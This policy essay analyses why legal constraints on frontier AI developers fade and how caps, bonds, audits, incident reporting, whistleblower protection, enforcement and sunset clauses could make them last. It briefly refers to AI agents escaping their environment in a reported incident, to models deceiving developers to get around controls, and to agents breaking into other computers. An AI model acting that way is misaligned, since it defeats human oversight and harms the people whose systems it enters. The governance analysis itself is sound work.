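Another method, by the economist Andreas Hagemann, uses many observations within each company. A developer might supply records of hundreds of test runs instead of one figure per quarter. The researcher must specify how much more variable the sued company could be than the others, and can check how far that limit would have to rise before the result disappeared. This method is more promising, but it still can't separate the lawsuit's effect from the effect of anything else that happened to A at the same time.

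Measuring more kinds of conduct raises the chance that one of them will appear to show fading by coincidence. If researchers follow six independent measures and the lawsuit has no effect, there is a 74 per cent chance that A will show the largest decline of the five developers on at least one of them. Researchers should therefore state in advance which measure matters most and how large a decline would count as fading.

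### What can look like fading

A measure of compliance effort can fall because compliance has become routine. After a lawsuit, lawyers may spend three weeks reviewing each set of test results. Two years later, software may check most of the results in a day and pass the difficult ones to a person. The time between testing and release shrinks, but the company may be just as careful. Researchers could check by submitting a model with a known dangerous flaw for review and seeing whether anyone stops its release. If someone does, the shorter review is not a sign of fading.

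Companies also replace old safeguards with better ones. A developer might replace a filter that blocks suspicious words with a monitor that reads whole conversations. A researcher counting the safeguards promised in the original settlement would record this as a loss. A better method is to identify what each safeguard was meant to prevent and test whether the developer's current system still prevents it, although companies are likely to describe any change as an improvement.

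Memory of an incident can fade at the same time as fear of a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's controls on its agents weaken during 2027, the decline will look like fading deterrence in an event study that starts with the lawsuit, even if engineers have just stopped worrying about another escape.

The difference between the lawsuits may help identify the cause of any fading. Eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, which had little to do with the escape. If protections for users last while controls on agents weaken, fading memory of the incident is the more likely cause. Anthropic also had incidents, but none of the ten states sued it. If both companies relax their controls at the same speed, that would also suggest fading memory of the incidents is the cause, though a comparison of two companies can only suggest an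 answer.

Faster AI progress is probably the hardest of these problems to correct for. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and reviews it for 30 days. If it later releases a model every six months and reviews each for 15 days, each review is half as long, but the developer still spends 30 days a year on reviews. Whether that counts as less caution depends on how much each model differs from the last. Progress can also hide fading when the review length stays the same, since 30 days may be enough for a simple chatbot but far too little for a model that can work alone for a week.

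The quarterly term c(t) removes such changes only if they affect every developer equally. A developer that speeds up more than its rivals will appear to lose its caution faster. Shimshack's simple models assume modest technical change, fairly static rules and managers whose attitudes don't change rapidly. He thought these assumptions were reasonable over about a decade in many industries, but in AI they may not hold for even a year.

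### Records to start keeping now

Most of the missing information is simple, but researchers may not be able to reconstruct it later. For each major model, they need the start and end dates of its safety tests, the version tested, any changes made afterwards, and the dates of internal use and public release. For each pause, they need to know when it began and ended and which work continued. A cloud provider's records of computing use could help confirm this.

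Incident records need four dates: when the event happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the authorities and when it told the public. Staffing figures need a fixed definition, such as the number of people who spend most of their time testing models or building safeguards. Researchers also need to know how long outside testers had access, what level of access they had, and whether the company could block or edit their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its own published safety reports, so those reports may leave out something a tester considered important.

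Outsiders can start now by archiving every version of developers' published safety frameworks and recording whether each change strengthens a commitment, weakens it or only moves it. Two people should classify the changes independently, because developers often present a weaker commitment as a clarification.

Enforcers should also record when they stop requesting documents or move staff to other cases. They have good reasons to keep those dates secret during a case, but they could publish them a few years later.

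Data collection should include developers that nobody has sued and start before the next lawsuit, because the estimate in the example above depended on a year of earlier data from all five companies. With so few companies, internal documents may eventually be better evidence than any of these statistics. A dated message in which a manager cancels a safety review because "the case is over" would be stronger evidence of fading than eight quarters of averages.

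## How to design constraints that last

Constraints weaken for reasons ranging from a regulator's loss of interest to a change in the technology, and no single device deals with all of them. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already include several devices, and lawmakers dropped others before the laws passed.

All three state laws put their main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1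 January 2027.

### Caps and bonds

A conditional cap protects against a regulator losing interest because it stays in place until someone lifts it, as the cap on Wells Fargo did. A court could forbid an AI developer to use more than 10^27 operations in any training run until an independent review confirmed that the developer's agents couldn't escape their test environment. Cloud providers could report how much computing power the developer used, so the court wouldn't have to rely on the developer's figures. The cap would fail if the developer learned to build more capable models with the same computing power, or if a friendly official lifted it early.

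New York and Illinois have adopted a rule with the same form. The New York State Senate's bill text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. But developers only have to list names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the Illinois penalty for operating without one at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a developer could ignore the requirement for a year at a cost of $365,000 plus fees. Lawmakers could make the rule much stronger by requiring a satisfactory audit instead of a form and raising the penalty.

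A bond would do something similar with money. Suppose a developer has to deposit $1 billion before a large training run, and gets it back only when a reviewer confirms that the developer met agreed safety conditions. If the money would otherwise earn 8 per cent, each year of delay costs the company $80 million without anyone having to sue. US law requires coal companies to post bonds before surface mining, so that there is money to restore the land. Some states let large companies guarantee their own bonds, which left those states exposed to restoration costs when several of the companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

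Compulsory insurance gives an insurer a reason to keep checking a developer's safeguards after regulators lose interest, because the insurer pays if something goes wrong. It can raise the premium when those safeguards weaken. However, insurers have few past AI accidents from which to estimate the risk, and they limit their payouts. If an accident could cause $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has little reason to care about the other $99 billion.

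### Evaluators and audits

Some US counties cleaned their air mainly on monitored days, which they knew in advance. Measuring on random, unannounced days would make polluting risky every day and would cost less than measuring daily.

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access like an employee's, could do the same at an AI developer. The evaluator would choose which internal model versions to test and when, and could read monitoring alerts and talk to staff. This would guard against unintended lapses and against conduct that changes when inspectors leave. It would also keep the regulator's information current when models change every few months.

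The arrangement can fail the way Facebook's privacy assessments did if the developer chooses and pays the evaluators. Evaluators may also become friendly with the developer's staff or hope for a job there. A regulator could reduce these risks by appointing the evaluators, rotating them, and forbidding the developer to dismiss them or edit their findings. Even then, someone with the power to stop a release has to act on the findings.

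Scheduled audits are less intrusive, and anyone can see when one is overdue. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster, developers must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. A future attorney general could therefore start an investigation with several years of evidence on file.

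Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a December 2026 panel that his state was considering how to handle this conflict (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, objected that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. He has a point, because a company with a weak framework can pass an audit that only checks whether it follows that framework.

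The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license competing organisations to verify developers' safety work and revoke the licences of unreliable verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model, argues that licensing verifiers this way would let testing methods improve without a new law each time. A verifier might fear losing its licence more than losing a client if officials were willing to revoke licences.

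### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Mandatory incident reports keep information coming in when a regulator isn't looking for it. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by putting off a formal conclusion. Large developers must also send all three states regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule just by informing the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree.

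The definition of an incident may exclude many of the most useful warnings. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. No one is known to have died or been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the narrow definition among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

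Whistleblower protection helps most when a company lets a practice lapse, since employees may notice years before a regulator does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

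Closing a safety team also leaves fewer people with this specific protection, although other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, even though outside testers may see the same problems. Illinois adopted California's protections, but the RAISE Act lacks them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a narrower law in Connecticut that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. These laws all depend on employees being willing to speak and officials following up.

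### Enforcers, penalties and funding

A constraint can survive one enforcer losing interest if several enforcers have separate mandates. If each of three has an even chance of still paying attention in five years, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will be is 87.5 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because all three gain and lose interest in response to the same news. Having several enforcers may also subject companies to conflicting demands.

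Letting private parties sue adds enforcers whom no official can reassign. None of the three state laws allows this for ordinary violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule it out, while California reserves civil penalties for the attorney general but lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Private suits work best when many people have already lost money, as bread buyers had. They are less suited to preventing a disaster, because nobody has a loss to claim for until it happens. Private plaintiffs may also want faster development, as shown by the subscribers who sued over a joint slowdown.

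Higher penalties for repeat violations can offset a decline in how likely companies think they are to be caught. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company's estimate of the risk of being caught halves every year, tripling the penalty makes up for about 19 months of decline. But these amounts are far too small. The developer in the earlier example gained $40 million a year by skipping tests, so it would still profit even if a $3 million penalty were certain. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or up to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Raising the penalty for repeat violations also has no effect until someone brings a first case.

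Dedicated funding protects a regulator from budget cuts. New York and Illinois charge large AI developers for the cost of administering their laws. But New York's charge funds the Department of Financial Services, while the attorney general has to bring the lawsuits. The department could therefore keep collecting reports even if the attorney general's lawyers had moved on to other work. Relying on a few companies for income might also make officials reluctant to upset them.

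### The laws compared

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Act also lets the European Commission demand information, test a model, and order its developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, wrote that OpenAI was asking for something close to the system that the EU had "just agreed to thin out".

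| Law | What continues without a fresh decision by an official | What depends on attention | What has been delayed or amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Duties to publish and follow a framework and report incidents; a yearly review of definitions | The attorney general must sue; the legislature must adopt any new definition | Legislators removed audits and cut the maximum penalty before passage |
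| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties; a disclosure statement every two years; charges that fund the regulator | The attorney general must sue; the regulator must use its power to write rules | A weaker version replaced the original in March 2026; starts in 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Annual audits and disclosure statements; charges that fund the regulator | The attorney general must sue; someone must act on the audits | Frameworks and audits start in 2028, a year after the other main duties |
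| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The Commission must investigate, order changes or fine | Fines could start only in August 2026, a year after the duties; Stanciuc reports an agreement to thin out the rules |

Much of the weakening in California and New York happened before the laws took effect. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped its audit requirement, which a committee had already delayed until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She said the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for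 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

These changes aren't good evidence that attention had faded. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the concessions may have been needed to pass any law. Illinois then passed a stronger law than either state's, which suggests that other legislatures can still build on weak first laws.

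### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. No federal statute had pre-empted the state frontier AI laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

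The Trump administration has tried other methods. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement arguing that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override these laws.

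Legal and political pressure can weaken state rules before a court decides whether they are valid. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure.

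The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt to settle the matter by statute. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to Capitol Releases. The version introduced in July 2026 would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in those areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

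Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. President Trump could still veto the bill. On Keith's panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler of the civil liberties group didn't expect one.

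Schruers argued for a single national standard because state rules can conflict. Some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. A single standard would be easier to follow, but if it replaced the state enforcers, one change of administration could weaken it everywhere. Trahan's revision would avoid this by letting states keep stricter rules. Even the July version would preserve generally applicable laws, so most of the consumer-protection claims against OpenAI would probably survive.

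### Why computing thresholds go out of date

Legislators like thresholds based on training computation because developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and large data centres are hard to hide. These thresholds work as long as training computation is a good guide to what a model can do. Caputo explains that this was roughly true while most progress came from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

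By early 2025, developers were also making models more capable by having them do more computation while answering a question. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore differ greatly in what they could do, but a law triggered only by training computation would treat them alike. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits because developers were running short of good text, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed.

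The state laws allow for part of this change. Their total for computation includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but not what a model uses after training to answer questions or work as an agent.

More efficient training creates another gap. Suppose it takes 4 × 10^26 operations to reach a dangerous capability in 2026, and half as many each year after that. By 2029, a company could reach it with 5 × 10^25 operations, below the states' threshold. The law might still cover the most advanced models but miss models trained with less computation that are as capable as those that originally worried legislators.

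Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover many harmless ones and spread the regulator's staff more thinly. The EU's approach is more flexible. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, and must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expects officials to rely heavily on the threshold anyway, because they can't evaluate every model.

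An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. The final version instead requires the state's technology department to make recommendations every year, starting by January 2027, but coverage changes only if the legislature adopts them.

### Making promises enforceable

Developers can create legal duties for themselves by making public promises. US consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about things that affect their decisions. Suppose a developer advertises that outsiders test every model before release, then stops the tests but leaves the claim on its website. An enforcer could call this deceptive without having to prove that the tests were necessary or the model was dangerous.

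A promise about the future is harder to enforce. A company that sincerely planned to pause under certain conditions and later changed its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, especially if it announced the change. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this problem by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, whether or not any customer relied on them. They also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

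Enforcement can discourage companies from making promises at all. Suppose a specific safety promise would earn a developer $5 million in goodwill, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it will later break the promise and owe $100 million. The expected liability is $10 million, so its lawyers will recommend something vaguer. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, the expected liability would be only $100,000. The developer would still make the promise, but the penalty would give the developer little reason to keep it.

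Legislators can make developers' frameworks less vague by requiring them to address particular subjects. The California and New York laws each list ten, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous and how it manages risks from internal use. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. But neither law sets a minimum standard of safety. A developer can also weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons. Requiring notice before the change, and keeping the old commitments in force for models already in training, would make it harder to drop a safeguard that was about to delay a release.

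### The case against lasting rules

Rules that are hard to weaken are often hard to correct. Legislators who wrote an AI safety law in early 2023 might have focused on what chatbots say and overlooked agents that break into other companies' computers. If that law were nearly impossible to change, developers would still be spending part of their safety budgets on the wrong problem.

A lasting rule can also block a better safeguard. Suppose the law requires a particular 30-day test, and researchers then invent one that finds more faults in five days. A developer that adopts the new test still has to run the old one, so it gains little by switching. The companies that sell the old test will lobby to keep it. Some apparent fading may therefore be useful, if officials stop enforcing a pointless requirement before legislators repeal it.

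Compliance costs may give large companies an advantage over smaller ones. An annual bill of $20 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 4 per cent for one earning $500 million. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and safety checks before release. Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The proposals may still be sound, but a durable law would preserve any advantage it gave large developers. The revenue thresholds in the state laws protect smaller companies only until they grow past them.

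Mistaken rules also harm people, for example by delaying a useful medicine or making software less secure. The people harmed may never know it, so they are less likely to campaign against a rule than the officials, auditors and companies that depend on it are to defend it. Legislators who don't yet know which safeguards work may be wiser to pass temporary rules and learn from them.

### Review, burden of proof and expiry

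This objection applies mostly to detailed requirements, such as a named test or a computing threshold. A general duty to show that safeguards work is less likely to become obsolete. Legislators could make the general duty permanent and have the details reviewed on a fixed schedule. The regulator would need power to change those details, since recommendations like California's can go unanswered. But the regulator could also use that power to weaken the rules, so the law should set a minimum level of protection and require the regulator to publish its reasons for any change.

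Under the three state laws, a developer may publish its risk assessment when it releases the model, and nobody has to approve it first. If the burden of proof were on the developer to show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, a release wouldn't go ahead just because the regulator was busy. The developer could offer the best evidence available at the time, including results from better tests as they were developed.

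Requiring a regulator to approve models could delay safe ones if the regulator were understaffed or too cautious. A 60-day deadline would help, but the law must specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If late applications were automatically approved or refused, an inattentive regulator could approve or block every model just by missing deadlines. Sending late cases to an independent panel might be better if the panel had its own staff and budget.

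The effect of a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, also depends on what happens if they do nothing. In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte released a draft bill that would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress renewed the override. Fiefia thought even this was too long, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A developer that releases a model every six months would release six in that time.

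If a safety duty expires, companies that dislike it only have to delay its renewal. Legislators could reverse this incentive by having a detailed testing rule expire after two years unless it is updated, and replacing it with a stricter general rule, such as no release without independent approval. Developers would then have a reason to help update the tests on time. But if Congress deadlocked, the strict rule might stay for years and hold back safe models.

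When a constraint expires, less is lost if the practice it required pays for itself, as better recruitment apparently did for former federal contractors. Delaying a profitable release doesn't pay for itself, so legislators should take the most care with this duty when deciding what happens if nobody acts.
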